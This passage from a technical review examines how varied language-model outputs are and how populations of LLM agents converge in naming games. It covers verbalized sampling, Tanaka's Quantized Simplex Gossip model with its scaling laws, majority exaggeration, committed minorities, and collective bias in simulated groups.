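Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined the original paper's best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time. The paper had described two clusters of answers, time as a river and time as a weaver. Of 2,150 answers that the original researchers shared, 90.2% used the river, 4.5% a thief and 3.3% weaving. Of 750 new answers from 15 models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, 80.5% used the river. The answers did concentrate, but on one idea rather than the two that the paper described. Time was also among the least varied of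 the twelve subjects that Schaeffer and colleagues tested.

Neither study includes human answers for comparison. The river is an old and common metaphor for time, so people might choose it as often as the models do. The critics ran a small pilot to find out, but did not use the supposedly human submissions because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

### What a mixture of models can add

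Agents built on several models can give more varied answers than agents built on one, but the gain depends on how the models differ. For example, if one model chooses the river 80% of the time and the thief 20%, and the other does the reverse, two random answers from an equal mix of the two models match 50% of the time, compared with 68% for either model alone. If instead both models choose the river 80% of the time and differ only in their second choice, mixing them adds a third option but only reduces the match rate from 68% to 66%.

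Average similarities allow a rough estimate for free text. Let the similarity be 0.82 within each model and 0.76 between any two, values compatible with those of Jiang and colleagues. A large set of answers from k models in equal shares then has a mean similarity of

0.82/k + 0.76 × (1 − 1/k).

The mean distance is 0.18 for one model, 0.21 for two and 0.228 for five, and it cannot exceed 0.24. Adding a second model achieves half of the possible increase, and each further model adds less. Mean distance does not count ideas, so a new model may still contribute a rare idea that barely changes the mean.

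The metaphors from 15 models illustrate both points. Schaeffer and colleagues used effective rank, which estimates how many directions the embeddings spread over and is computed from eigenvalues, much as the Vendi score is. Across the twelve subjects, it averaged 17.4 within a single model and 43.7 for all models together. Part of this increase came from the larger number of answers, 750 instead of 50. For the subject of time, the river remained the most common metaphor in the combined set, and much of the variety came from five models that sometimes listed several metaphors in one answer.

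Mixing models may add more variety in the naming game, because the letters that won most often differed between models. For open-ended work, Chen and colleagues warn that models often share training data and alignment objectives, citing *Artificial Hivemind* and a 2025 paper by Wenger and Kenett. Agents built on such models can repeat a shared preference even if the models come from different companies. Jiang and colleagues also mention shared data and training on model-written text as possible reasons why models' outputs are similar, but they did not test either.

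### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Verbalized sampling changes the request instead of the model. The user asks for, say, five jokes and a probability for each, instead of one joke. Zhang and colleagues reason that a heavily narrowed model gives the most typical response to whatever it receives. When asked for a joke, it therefore gives one familiar joke, but when asked for a distribution, its most typical response contains several different jokes. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet listed US states with probabilities. Averaged over ten trials, the probabilities came close to the frequencies of the states' names in a large collection of pretraining text, whereas direct requests kept producing states such as California and Texas.

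In creative writing, the method raised measured diversity to between 1.6 and 2.1 times that of direct requests. People also rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), which makes it possible to separate the effect of asking for a list from that of asking for probabilities:

| Task | One answer per request | Five answers | Five answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
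| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

The list alone accounts for 93% of the gain for jokes but almost none for stories, so nearly all of the gain for stories came from the probabilities or the wording that goes with them.

Verbalized sampling had a mixed effect on quality. A language model judge scored outputs from the basic version somewhat lower, though the drop was smaller for larger models. Versions that asked the model to reason first, or to give further answers over several turns, improved the quality of larger models' writing. On 40 factual questions with many correct answers, almost all responses remained correct. On Tulu-3, verbalized sampling kept the diversity of poems at around 30% after preference training, about two thirds of the base model's level. This suggests that training made the variety less likely to appear after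 an ordinary request but did not erase it.

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) later found less benefit from verbalized sampling when it compared the method with a plain request for all possible answers to simple questions. The table shows coverage, the percentage of possible answers found, with up to 100 answers generated.

| Request | Llama 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request for all answers | 92.4 | 92.8 |
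| The same, with probabilities | 93.8 | 87.2 |
| System-prompt version, without probabilities | 83.0 | 76.3 |
| System-prompt version, with probabilities (the original method) | 89.3 | 77.6 |

Probabilities helped in three of the four comparisons, but the plain request beat the original method with both models. Wording mattered more than the probabilities. These questions have answers that a model can list, so the result may not hold for stories or research ideas.

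*Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) found that models' stated probabilities can be overconfident, though it did not test verbalized sampling. For GPT-4.1-mini, the frequencies in ten sampled answers were more accurate than the stated probabilities, but for GPT-5.4-nano they were less accurate. If software uses overconfident probabilities to choose among five candidates, it will pick the candidate rated most likely too often and lose some of the variety in the list.

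Rewording a request can also make outputs more varied. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their metaphor prompt. The strongest, which described the model as a poet known for startling imagery, raised effective rank within a single model from 17.4 to 28.9. The evidence for more ideas was weaker, since the effective number of ideas went from 3.34 to 3.99, a difference that chance could explain. The share of answers too unclear to classify also roughly doubled under the strongest rewordings. Nobody rated the quality of these answers, so some of the extra spread may come from obscure writing.

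### Training a model for diversity

A change in training would apply by default, so users would not have to choose a suitable prompt every time. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) and *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) both look for remedies in training. The first also addresses the opposite problem, outputs that vary too much.

The formula for reward training shows why such a remedy can cost quality. Suppose developers add a bonus of τ times the entropy of the model's answers. The optimum becomes

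p*(y) ∝ q(y)^((α + β)/(β + τ)) × exp(true quality/(β + τ)).

If τ equals α, the first power is 1 and the effect of familiarity bias disappears. But an entropy bonus rewards any kind of variety, including mistakes, so it also reduces the weight of true quality from 1/β to 1/(α + β). With α twice β, as in the earlier example, that weight falls to a third of what it was. If a good answer would otherwise be 1,000 times as likely as an equally familiar bad one, the bonus makes it only ten times as likely, and the bad answer's share of the two rises from 0.1% to 9%. Raising the temperature would have the same effect if it acted on whole answers.

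Developers could instead subtract an estimate of the familiarity bias from the reward itself. If the estimate is right, the power returns to 1 and true quality keeps its full weight. If it is too high, training begins to favour text for being unusual. With α twice β, subtracting twice the correct amount makes the power −1, and reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.19, 0.32 and 0.48. Over all possible texts, a negative power would favour gibberish most, because the reference model gives gibberish the lowest probability.

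## How sampling noise alone can bring a group to agreement

Suppose every agent in a group gives three labels the same probability. No label is correct, and the agents receive only one another's answers. Tanaka shows how such a group can still settle on one label. His paper includes a mathematical model of the process with idealised agents, called Quantized Simplex Gossip, and naming games played by real language models.

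### How the model works

In Quantized Simplex Gossip, each of N agents holds a list of K probabilities, one for each label. A simplex is the set of all such lists, and "gossip" is a term from computer networking for exchanges between random pairs. "Quantized" means that agents send whole labels instead of the probabilities behind them. Each interaction has three steps:

1. Chance picks one agent as the speaker and another as the listener.
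2. The speaker draws m labels independently from its own probabilities and sends them. The same label can come up more than once.
3. The listener moves its probabilities a fraction α of the way towards the shares of the labels in the message.

If x is the listener's list and y is the list of shares in the message, the listener's new list is

(1 − α)x + αy.

The speaker's list stays the same. Each message has little effect on the listener when α is small, and the listener adopts the message completely when α = 1.

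Suppose each message contains one label, α = 0.5, and every agent gives each of three labels, A, B and C, a probability of one third. The first speaker draws A by chance. The listener's probability for A rises to two thirds, and those for B and C fall to one sixth each. When this listener speaks, it will name A two times out of three, and its listeners will move towards A as well.

This happens through mutual in-context learning. A fixed source would keep producing each label a third of the time, so later samples would pull an agent back toward equal proportions. In a group, later samples come from agents that earlier samples have already shifted, so nothing pulls the group's average back to where it started.

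### Why samples move a group and full probabilities do not

As a baseline, Tanaka considers agents that send their full list of probabilities, which is the limit of very large m. If all agents start with the same list, each listener receives a copy of its own list and nothing changes. If they start with different lists, their differences gradually average out. For example, if half the group gives A a probability of 0.9 and the other half gives it 0.1, all the agents end up with similar probabilities, typically close to 0.5, and the group remains undecided.

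Sampling adds a second effect, which appears in U, the sum of the squared average probabilities. Let x̄ be the population's average list. Only the listener changes, so one interaction moves x̄ by (α/N)(y − x), and U changes by

(2α/N) x̄·(y − x) + (α²/N²)|y − x|².

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results, and |y − x|² is the sum of the squared differences between the entries.

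We now average over every possible speaker, listener and draw. Each agent is equally likely to speak, and its messages match its probabilities on average, so the average of y is x̄. Each agent is also equally likely to listen, so the average of x is x̄ too, and the first term averages to zero. The second term is a sum of squares, so it is positive whenever the message differs from the listener's list. U therefore rises on average, even though no label has an advantage.

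From the even state, the size of the rise is easy to compute. With one label per message, y has a 1 for that label and zeros elsewhere, while every entry of x is 1/K. The squared differences add up to

(1 − 1/K)² + (K − 1)(1/K)² = 1 − 1/K.

A message with m independent draws varies less, and its squared distance from the speaker's probabilities is on average 1/m as large. The expected rise in U per interaction is therefore

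(α²/(mN²))(1 − 1/K).

For 24 agents, three labels, one label per message and α = 0.5, the first message raises U by about 0.0003, from 0.3333 to 0.3336. The formula contains N² because one listener makes up 1/N of the average, and U depends on the square of the shift.

As in the copying game, the expected share of each label never changes. The average U minus 1/K equals the variance of each label's share between runs, summed over the labels, so the rise in U directly measures random drift.

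### How long agreement takes

The noise weakens as agents become more certain. An agent that gives A a probability of 0.99 almost always says A, so its messages rarely move a listener who holds the same view. To describe the whole course of a run, Tanaka assumes that all agents hold roughly the same probabilities at any one time, which physicists call a mean-field approximation. The factor 1 − 1/K then becomes 1 − U, and after t interactions

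U(t) = 1 − (1 − 1/K) exp(−α²t/(mN²)).

Solving for the time at which U reaches a threshold U* gives

t = (mN²/α²) ln((1 − 1/K)/(1 − U*)).

For the example above and a threshold of 0.9, N²/α² is 2,304 and the logarithm is 1.897, so the group needs about 4,370 interactions, or 182 population rounds. The table shows the effect of changing one setting at a time.

| Setting | Interactions | Population rounds |
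|---|---|---|
| 24 agents, one label per message, α = 0.5 | 4,370 | 182 |
| 48 agents | 17,480 | 364 |
| Two labels per message | 8,740 | 364 |
| α = 0.1 | 109,270 | 4,553 |

Doubling the group's size quadruples the number of interactions needed to reach agreement but only doubles the number of rounds, because each round contains twice as many interactions. More informative messages slow agreement because they carry less noise.

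The mean-field assumption makes these times too long. Disagreement between agents puts messages further from listeners' own probabilities, so U rises faster than the approximation predicts. Tanaka also gives exact formulas for the expected change in U and in the disagreement. With these formulas, the average U in the example reaches 0.9 after about 3,270 interactions, a quarter sooner than with the approximation. At α = 1, reaching 0.9 takes about 22 population rounds instead of 46. Tanaka reports that disagreement has the opposite effect when α is small, but his exact formula does not support this. The times grow with N² under both the approximation and the exact formulas.

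In simulations of the model, the one-step rise in U matched the formula, including its dependence on m. These simulations check the algebra, but they contain no language models, so they provide no evidence about how real agents respond to a message.

### Copying outright and moving part of the way

When α = 1 and each message contains one label, a listener gives the label it has just heard a probability of 1 and forgets everything else. Once every agent has listened at least once, each holds a single label, and the process becomes the copying game, in which a label's chance of winning equals its starting share.

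A label's starting share here is its share of the agents' probability, so a label can win even if no agent is committed to it at the start. If all 24 agents begin with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for A, B and C, A wins 50% of the runs, B 30% and C 20%. Half of the runs therefore end in agreement on a label that every agent initially considered less likely than A.

When α is below 1, an agent cannot become certain of a label in a finite number of steps. With α = 0.5, an agent that starts with equal probabilities and hears A ten times in a row still gives B and C a combined probability of 0.00065. In Tanaka's simulations, each run tended to settle on one label, but he does not prove that such groups always approach consensus. His formal results for partial updates concern the average change in one interaction, and the mean-field curve is an approximation.

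A standard theorem in probability seems to close most of this gap. A quantity that stays between 0 and 1 and has no expected change converges to some value in almost every run. A label's average share can converge only if messages stop changing listeners' probabilities, and when messages are sampled, this happens only if all agents are nearly certain of the same label. Each share therefore tends to zero or one, and a label's chance of winning is again its initial average probability. The argument doesn't limit how long a particular run may take.

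### Tests with GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5

Tanaka tested the predictions on populations of OpenAI's GPT-4o and of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. In each prompt, Tanaka gave an object a code such as "ref_07", listed three invented five-letter labels such as "hdsad" and "vokhg" in shuffled order, showed the last ten labels the agent had heard, and asked for one label. Agents received no reward and started with empty memories.

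Tanaka tested groups of 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 12, 16, 24 and 32 agents, with five trials for each size and model. Each trial lasted 30N interactions, or 30 population rounds, where N is the number of agents. In both models, the early rise in U per interaction fell roughly as 1/N², and the number of interactions before U first reached 0.9 grew roughly as N². For each model, a single value of α fitted to all group sizes also described the overall shape of the curves well. Tanaka shows three trials with GPT-4o groups of 24, each won by a different label.

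In a second experiment, Tanaka varied the message length, m. Groups of four GPT-4o agents chose among ten labels for 120 interactions, and the speaker sent one, two, three or four labels, with repeats allowed. Each length had ten trials. The early rise in U was roughly proportional to 1/m, as predicted.

In the model, the m labels are independent draws, but a language model writes them one after another, so each label can depend on the earlier ones. If the language model avoided repeats, the noise would shrink faster than 1/m. Four different labels out of ten would have one sixth of the noise of a single label, compared with one quarter for independent draws. A longer message might also move the listener further, which would counteract this reduction. The observed trend suggests that both effects were small or that they roughly cancelled out, but data from four message lengths and one group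 size are not enough to tell which.

### How far the results support the model

Tanaka estimated α from the same curves that the model then described, so the theory did not predict how quickly the groups would agree. The test concerns only how that speed changes with group size and message length. Each average is also very uncertain because it comes from only five trials. Five trials at any one group size can hardly show that the labels were equally likely to win, because even with three equally likely labels, at least one would win none of the five trials 38% of the time.

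Sampling error also lowers the measured rise in U, most of all in the smallest groups, because Tanaka estimated U from one answer per agent. If agents hold the same probabilities, the measured rise is half the true rise in a group of two and 97% of it in a group of 32. Early drift should therefore appear to fall slightly less steeply than 1/N² as group size increases, even if the model is exactly right.

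The consensus times leave out slow trials. Tanaka averaged only over trials that also ended above the threshold, and no trial could last longer than 30N interactions. If the time to agree grows as N² while the limit grows as N, more trials drop out of the average in larger groups, leaving the fast ones. The true consensus time could therefore grow more steeply with N than the plotted average does.

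The same limit, which gave a group of 32 only 960 interactions to agree, raises a question about the mechanism. At α = 1, the highest value the model allows, agents copy every message outright. Agreement then takes 1,943 interactions by the mean-field formula and about 960 by the exact formulas. Groups of 32 could therefore enter the average only if they agreed at roughly the speed of these agents or happened to agree unusually fast by chance.

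But these agents had ten labels in memory. If an agent repeated labels in proportion to their frequency in a full memory, it would respond much more weakly to one new label, with α nearer 0.1. Early messages have more influence because they enter an almost empty memory, but this lasts only about ten rounds. Fast agreement in large groups would therefore suggest that something besides sampling noise contributed.

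### Models that overstate the majority

In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) repeated Tanaka's experiment with 24 Claude Haiku 4.5 agents and three labels. Each agent's memory started empty and could hold 20 labels. Groups agreed within the limit of 60 population rounds, and different random seeds produced different winners, which supports the claim that chance picks the label.

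They also measured how a model's answer depends on the contents of its memory. They showed 18 models memories with 66 different mixtures of three labels and compared each label's share of the memory with the probability that the model would say it. The probability rose with the share, but models tended to say the majority label more often than its share. For two labels, Minegishi and colleagues describe the probability of saying a label with share q as

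q + w q(1 − q)(2q − 1),

where w measures how strongly the model exaggerates the majority. At w = 0, an agent with a memory that is 60% A says A 60% of the time. At w = 2.52, it says A 72% of the time. Their estimates for nine openly available models ranged from 0.22 to 3.44 and were higher for larger models within each family.

Tanaka's derivation relies on the average message matching the speaker's memory. A positive w breaks this assumption, so the first term in the change of U no longer averages to zero once one label leads. If the labels start exactly even, sampling noise still has to produce the first lead, which exaggeration then enlarges. With three labels, a memory of 20 and w = 3, a small lead grows by a factor of about 2.7 every 20 population rounds, or about 20 in 60 rounds.

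Proportional copying would be far slower. With α = 1/20, Tanaka's formula gives about 18,000 population rounds for 24 agents. A memory that drops its oldest label is noisier than the formula assumes, but agreement would still take thousands of rounds. Sampling noise alone therefore cannot explain why the Haiku groups agreed within 60 rounds, although which label wins is still a matter of chance.

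Tanaka's appendix covers a related case in which speakers sample at a temperature below 1. They then overstate whichever label they already favour, so small leads grow even without noise. His main derivation and the N² law that follows from it do not include this effect.

The prompt may strengthen the effect. Both research groups told agents that "both players are choosing a label for the same referent in repeated interactions". A model could easily read this as a coordination task and follow the majority for that reason, even though the sentence mentions no reward for matching. Neither group compared results with and without the sentence.

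### Other measurements of how agreement slows with size

Minegishi and colleagues measured how many interactions groups needed to reach consensus when they mixed a large, a medium and a small model from the same family. Each model's agents began with a memory full of their own label. The number of interactions grew as N^1.3 to N^1.4, where N is the number of agents. It rose 14- to 19-fold from 3 to 24 agents, whereas growth with N² would give a 64-fold rise.

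The effect of memory length also fits majority-following better than pure sampling noise. If each new label replaces one of the H labels an agent remembers, and agents repeat labels in proportion to how often they appear in memory, α is about 1/H and the time to agree should grow as H². If agents instead exaggerate the majority, a lead grows at a rate proportional to 1/H, so the time should grow roughly in proportion to H. The measured time grew as H to a power between 0.6 and 0.9. Neither result is a direct retest of Tanaka's law, because these groups contained different models and started in open disagreement.

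The mixed groups also depart from the rule that a label's chance of winning equals its initial share. With 12 agents of a larger model and 12 of a smaller one, each label should win half the time. Instead, Claude Opus 5's label beat Haiku 4.5's in 39 of 48 trials, and GPT-5's beat GPT-5-mini's in 32 of 48. Minegishi and colleagues attribute this to larger models exaggerating more strongly, so that their agents keep repeating their own label while the smaller model's agents adopt it. The estimates of w fit this explanation, but they come from the same runs it is meant to explain. When Minegishi and colleagues mixed three models of similar size from different families, the labels won 39%, 36% and 25% of trials, and no model was clearly dominant.

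*Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) uses a different game with 50 to 150 agents. Each agent keeps a list of words. The speaker names a word from its list, and the listener, a language model, answers yes or no when asked whether to add it. After a yes, both agents discard all other words. After a no, the listener adds the word to its list. In the classical version without language models, the number of interactions needed to reach consensus grows as N^1.5, where N is the number of agents.

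Averaged over temperatures, the exponent was 1.61 for Llama 3.1 8B, 1.28 for Mistral 7B and 1.59 for Phi-3 14B. For Llama, it rose from about 1.3 at low temperature to about 2.0 at a temperature of 2. These exponents are rough because the largest group was only three times the size of the smallest. The game also gives a listener a word even when it declines to add it, and this rule may affect the exponents as much as the models do. Still, these figures and those from mixed groups cast doubt on whether N² is a general law for language models.

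### When agents cannot all meet, or do not move towards the message

In Tanaka's model, every agent can meet every other, but in practice an agent may exchange messages with only a few others or a single coordinator. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of 1,000 to 100,000 agents on several kinds of network. The agents drew answers from tables of response probabilities that earlier researchers had extracted from four language models. Agents earned points when their answers matched.

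With tables taken from QwQ-32B, groups of 10,000 agents with four neighbours each took 1.3 to 12.2 times as long to agree as groups in which any two agents could meet, depending on the pair of words. With 16 neighbours each, they took at most 1.8 times as long for any pair. Groups also agreed faster in denser networks with GPT-4o and Phi-4, but with Llama 3.1 70B they agreed sooner in sparse networks for some pairs. These results cannot show how much sparse contact would slow Tanaka's groups, because the effect depends on the model and the simulations were of a rewarded game.

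*Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) used language models as the agents, in eight networks of 16 agents with three neighbours each. De Nobili and colleagues describe a networked naming game by Mehdizadeh and Hilbert in which longer memory slowed agreement in decentralised networks. Centralised networks settled faster, but into separate camps rather than on the single winner that the model predicts.

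Tanaka also assumes that a listener always moves towards the message and that exchanges leave the group's expected average unchanged. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, tested similar assumptions on eight small models. He measured how strongly a model believed a statement, such as a popular myth about goldfish memory, before and after it heard a peer's view. Across 73,080 exchanges, some models moved away from the peer's position, and exchanges shifted the pair's average belief.

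A shift in the average is systematic drift, which neutral sampling cannot produce. But these statements have meaning and are true or false, so models can accept or reject them based on their content. The finding limits how far the neutral model extends to discussions of fact, but it does not contradict results for meaningless labels.

### What agreement is evidence of

In the naming games with invented labels, agents agree even though they have nothing to reason about. Tanaka concludes that agreement in a population of language models is not, on its own, evidence of collective reasoning.

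If groups that reason and groups that merely copy one another both nearly always agree, then agreement is almost no evidence of whether a group reasoned or copied. Majority-following weakens this evidence further, because it lets groups without any relevant information agree within a few dozen rounds.

In the copying game, every final label is a copy of one agent's original label, so 24 matching answers may contain only as much information as one random draw. Collecting each agent's answer before the agents interact prevents this, but agents running the same model still share errors from its training.

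Ferreira (2026), in *Cognitive Cells*, puts a number on those shared errors. He proposes that researchers describe small models with a short list of measured properties, much as engineers describe electronic components. One of them is ρ, the correlation between copies in whether they answer correctly. N copies then count as about

N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent voters. For Qwen2.5-1.5B on arithmetic problems, ρ was 0.58, so 24 copies that never communicate are worth about 1.7 independent voters. Ferreira treats this as a cautious estimate. When wrong answers are scattered over many values, the correct one can still win a vote with less than half of the answers.

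Ferreira also uses Tanaka's update rule to describe groups that discuss a question until they agree. He replaces α with "persuadability", which he measures as how far a model's answers shift when a peer argues for a different one. Persuadability was 0.07 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 0.25 for a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family. If these values could be used as α, the larger model's groups would agree about 13 times as fast.

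The paper lists the boundary between drift and selection as untested, so it applies the theory without providing new evidence for it. How easily an argument about arithmetic persuades a model may also differ from how strongly a meaningless label in its memory influences it. The paper mistakenly describes √(η²/N), where η is persuadability, as the size of the noise per interaction, when it is the size per population round.

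He did test whether discussion adds anything to separate answers. On 60 arithmetic problems, a majority vote among 16 copies of the smaller model was right 52% of the time. Debate among four copies over four rounds, a shared notepad and a chain of successive revisions each scored 50%, with about the same number of tokens. The difference from the vote was well within the margin of error. Using the same number of tokens for further independent votes would have scored about nine percentage points higher than any of the three.

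## How group size and weak preferences decide the outcome

In the copying game, a slight advantage barely changes the odds in a small group but almost always decides the outcome in a large one. Groups of language models show a similar pattern. Even if the agents had no preference before they met, one can arise from how they respond to their memories.

### Biased groups of unbiased agents

Ashery and colleagues ran their rewarded naming game with four models: Llama-2-70b-Chat, Llama-3-70B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct from Meta, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic. Groups of 24 agents, with ten letters to choose from, settled on a common letter. This took at most about 15 population rounds for every model except Llama-2.

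The researchers reduced the choice to the letters Q and M and ran 40 groups for each model to find out whether groups favour one option. They also tested single agents with empty memories, 5,000 times for Llama-3 and 10,000 times for each of the other models. The single agents showed no statistically significant preference in any model, yet most of the groups settled on M.

| Model | Single agents choosing M | Runs won by M |
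|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 48.7% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1 | 50.8% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama-2 | 50.1% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 |

Collective bias is the tendency of repeated runs to settle on one option more often than the others. Individual bias is an agent's preference before any interaction. The evidence for collective bias is weakest for Claude. One letter won 26 of its 40 runs, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 8% of the time if both letters were equally likely to win. The evidence is strongest for Llama-3, where the letter Q lost every run even though individual agents slightly preferred it.

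The bias comes from how agents respond to what they remember. After one round, Llama-3.1 agents chose the two letters about equally often overall. The bias appeared after two rounds, among agents that had failed to match both times and had switched letters in between. They chose their last partner's letter 85% of the time when it was M, but only 45% of the time when it was Q. Averaged over the eight most likely memories, the share of M was 56%. Each additional M then enters another agent's memory, so the imbalance can grow.

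Instruction training does not seem to be necessary for this effect. Ashery and colleagues also measured choice probabilities in the base version of Llama-3.1, using two random six-character strings as names. The model gave one string a probability of 50.6% with an empty memory and 63% on average after one round.

### Committed minorities

Ashery and colleagues also tested whether a few agents could overturn a convention. They filled every agent's memory with one letter, then introduced a committed minority of agents that always played the other letter. The critical mass is the smallest committed minority that converts the whole group. They counted a group as converted when 95% of its last 3N interactions matched, where N is the number of agents. For all models except Llama-3, the conversion had to happen within 30 population rounds.

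| Model | Group size | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama-3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Llama-2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |

In all three Llama models, M was harder to overturn than Q. Llama-3.1 groups that started in full agreement on Q switched to M without any committed agents. At the other extreme, two thirds of a Llama-2 group had to commit to Q before the rest gave up M. Ashery and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment with people in which a quarter of the group was enough.

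These thresholds are approximate because one agent is 4% of a group of 24 and the researchers ran each test only ten times. For Llama-3, they ran each test three times and gave the agents a shorter memory of three rounds. Some minorities below the measured thresholds might also succeed if they had more than 30 rounds, since in the copying game a single committed agent would eventually convert everyone. Its word can never disappear, while the other word can.

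### Adding a weak preference to the neutral model

How strong must a preference be to overcome chance? Tanaka answers this by adding a weak preference, h, to his neutral model with two labels. If a speaker's probability for the favoured label is p, the speaker now draws that label with probability

p e^h / (p e^h + 1 − p).

This multiplies the label's odds by e^h. With h = 0.01, an undecided speaker names the favoured label 50.25% of the time. As before, listeners move their probabilities a fraction α of the way towards a message of m labels.

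If all N agents hold roughly the same probability p, the preference raises p by about αh p(1 − p) per population round. Sampling noise also moves p, with a variance of about α² p(1 − p)/(mN) per round. Dividing the push by the variance gives mNh/α. The factor p(1 − p) cancels out, so the balance between preference and noise stays the same throughout a run. From an even start, the favoured label wins with a probability of about

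1 / (1 + exp(−mNh/α)).

Preference begins to outweigh chance when the exponent is around 1, which happens near N = α/(mh). Larger groups and longer messages make preference more decisive by reducing the noise. A higher α makes it less decisive because the noise grows in proportion to α², while the push from preference grows only in proportion to α.

When h = 0.01, α = 0.5 and each message contains one label, the crossover is near 50 agents, as shown in the middle column of the table.

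| Agents | Favoured label wins (Tanaka's formula) | Adjusted for disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| 50 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| 200 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| 800 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |

The last column corrects for the assumption that all agents hold similar probabilities. This assumption fails completely at α = 1. Every agent soon becomes certain of one label, and multiplying the odds of a certain label changes nothing, so the preference stops having any effect. At lower values of α, disagreement between agents weakens the preference's effect and adds noise. When each message contains one label, correcting for the typical amount of disagreement multiplies the exponent by about 1 − α. In the example, this halves the exponent and moves the crossover to about 100 agents.

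The formula also shows that an individual bias too small to detect can still affect which label wins. A test with 10,000 samples can easily miss a preference of 51% to 49% (h = 0.04). In a group of 24 with α = 0.5, that preference would give the favoured label a 72% to 87% chance of winning. An undetected preference could therefore account for part of the collective bias that Ashery and colleagues found. It does not explain the Llama-3 result well, because single agents leaned the opposite way from the group.

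### The Dog and Cat experiment

Tanaka tested the effect of group size with live GPT-4o agents that chose between the labels Dog and Cat. The runs differed greatly in groups of 8, but Cat won consistently in groups of 800. The chance that a given label won changed with group size, much as the theory predicts.

These results support the claim that large groups turn a weak preference into a predictable outcome. They are a weaker test of the formula, because Tanaka reports no separate measurement of h from single agents and no value of α for this experiment. GPT-4o agents may also exaggerate the majority, as other models do. That would make large groups more predictable, because chance gives one label a smaller initial lead in a large group, so a slight preference is more likely to decide which label gets the lead that the agents then enlarge.

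In another version of the theory, Tanaka replaces the preference with a sampling temperature, T. A temperature below 1 enlarges any lead, and a temperature above 1 pulls the group back towards an even split, but neither favours a particular label.

Tanaka's paper gives two versions of the number that marks this crossover. The appendix has

(mN/α) × |1/T − 1|,

while the caption of the figure with the Dog and Cat results has mN/2 in place of mN/α. The two agree only if α = 2, but α cannot exceed 1. The appendix version follows from its derivation, which divides the growth rate of a lead, α|1/T − 1|, by the rate of sampling noise, α²/(mN). The difference is substantial. With T = 0.99, α = 0.5 and one label per message, the crossover is near 50 agents by the appendix and near 200 by the caption.

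### Simulating groups from measured choices

Running thousands of live agents many times is expensive, so Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, measured how models choose and used the results to simulate groups. They tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B on eleven pairs of words, such as "her" and "his" or "short" and "tall". They used the same rules, scores and five-round memory as Ashery and colleagues.

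Each remembered round has four possible combinations of the agent's word and its partner's, so a memory of up to five rounds has 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 possible states. For each state, the researchers gave the model the matching prompt, read its scores for the two words and converted them into probabilities. Simulated agents then chose their words using these probabilities, without calling the model again.

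In an earlier preprint with the same title, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) checked this shortcut against text that the models generated. For Phi-4 with a memory of three rounds, the measured and generated choices differed significantly in 4 of 64 states, where chance alone would produce about three. Simulated and live groups also showed similar collective biases in three comparisons, two with Phi-4 and one with Llama. The comparisons did not include GPT-4o or QwQ-32B, so the evidence for the method is less direct for those models.

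### Amplified, created and reversed preferences

In simulated groups of 24, collective bias differed from individual bias in three ways. Interaction can amplify a preference that single agents already have. Single Llama and GPT-4o agents preferred "Mexican" to "American", and their groups chose "Mexican" even more often. Interaction can also create a preference. Single agents of both models were neutral between "White" and "African", but their groups favoured "African". Interaction can even reverse a preference, as when single agents preferred "straight" to "gay" but the groups favoured "gay".

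Flint and colleagues call these effects "collective misalignment", meaning a gap between individual and group preferences, not a conflict with human values. The classical naming game can produce amplification if agents have a fixed preference, but it cannot produce creation or reversal, which require agents whose preference depends on what they remember.

Single-agent tests are a poor guide to which word a group will choose. When tested alone, agents from all four models had nearly the same preference between "her" and "his". Yet groups built on QwQ-32B and Phi-4 favoured "her", while those built on GPT-4o and Llama favoured "his".

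### Basins of attraction

To explain these outcomes, Flint and colleagues derived an equation for an infinitely large group, in which chance averages out. Let x_k be the share of agents in memory state k, and let P_k(i, j) be the probability that an agent in state i moves to state k after meeting an agent in state j. The shares then change according to

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j).

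The term −x_k removes agents from state k as they interact. The double sum covers every possible meeting and adds the agents that arrive in state k. The product x_i x_j is the probability that a random meeting pairs an agent in state i with one in state j. Time is scaled so that each agent interacts once per unit of time on average.

A group that fully agrees on a word keeps using it if agents who remember only one word always repeat it. This consensus is stable if the group returns to it after a small disturbance. Its basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which the group eventually settles on it.

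A simplified version with one variable shows how basins work. Let x be the share of agents that use word A, and suppose that

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(x − c).

The share of agents choosing A, x, rises if it is above the boundary c and falls if it is below. If single agents are neutral, the group starts at x = 0.5. With c = 0.4, A wins, so interaction has created a preference. If single agents choose A 55% of the time, the group starts at x = 0.55. Interaction then amplifies the preference if c = 0.5, because A wins, and reverses it if c = 0.6, because B wins. Testing agents individually measures the starting share but doesn't show where the boundary is.

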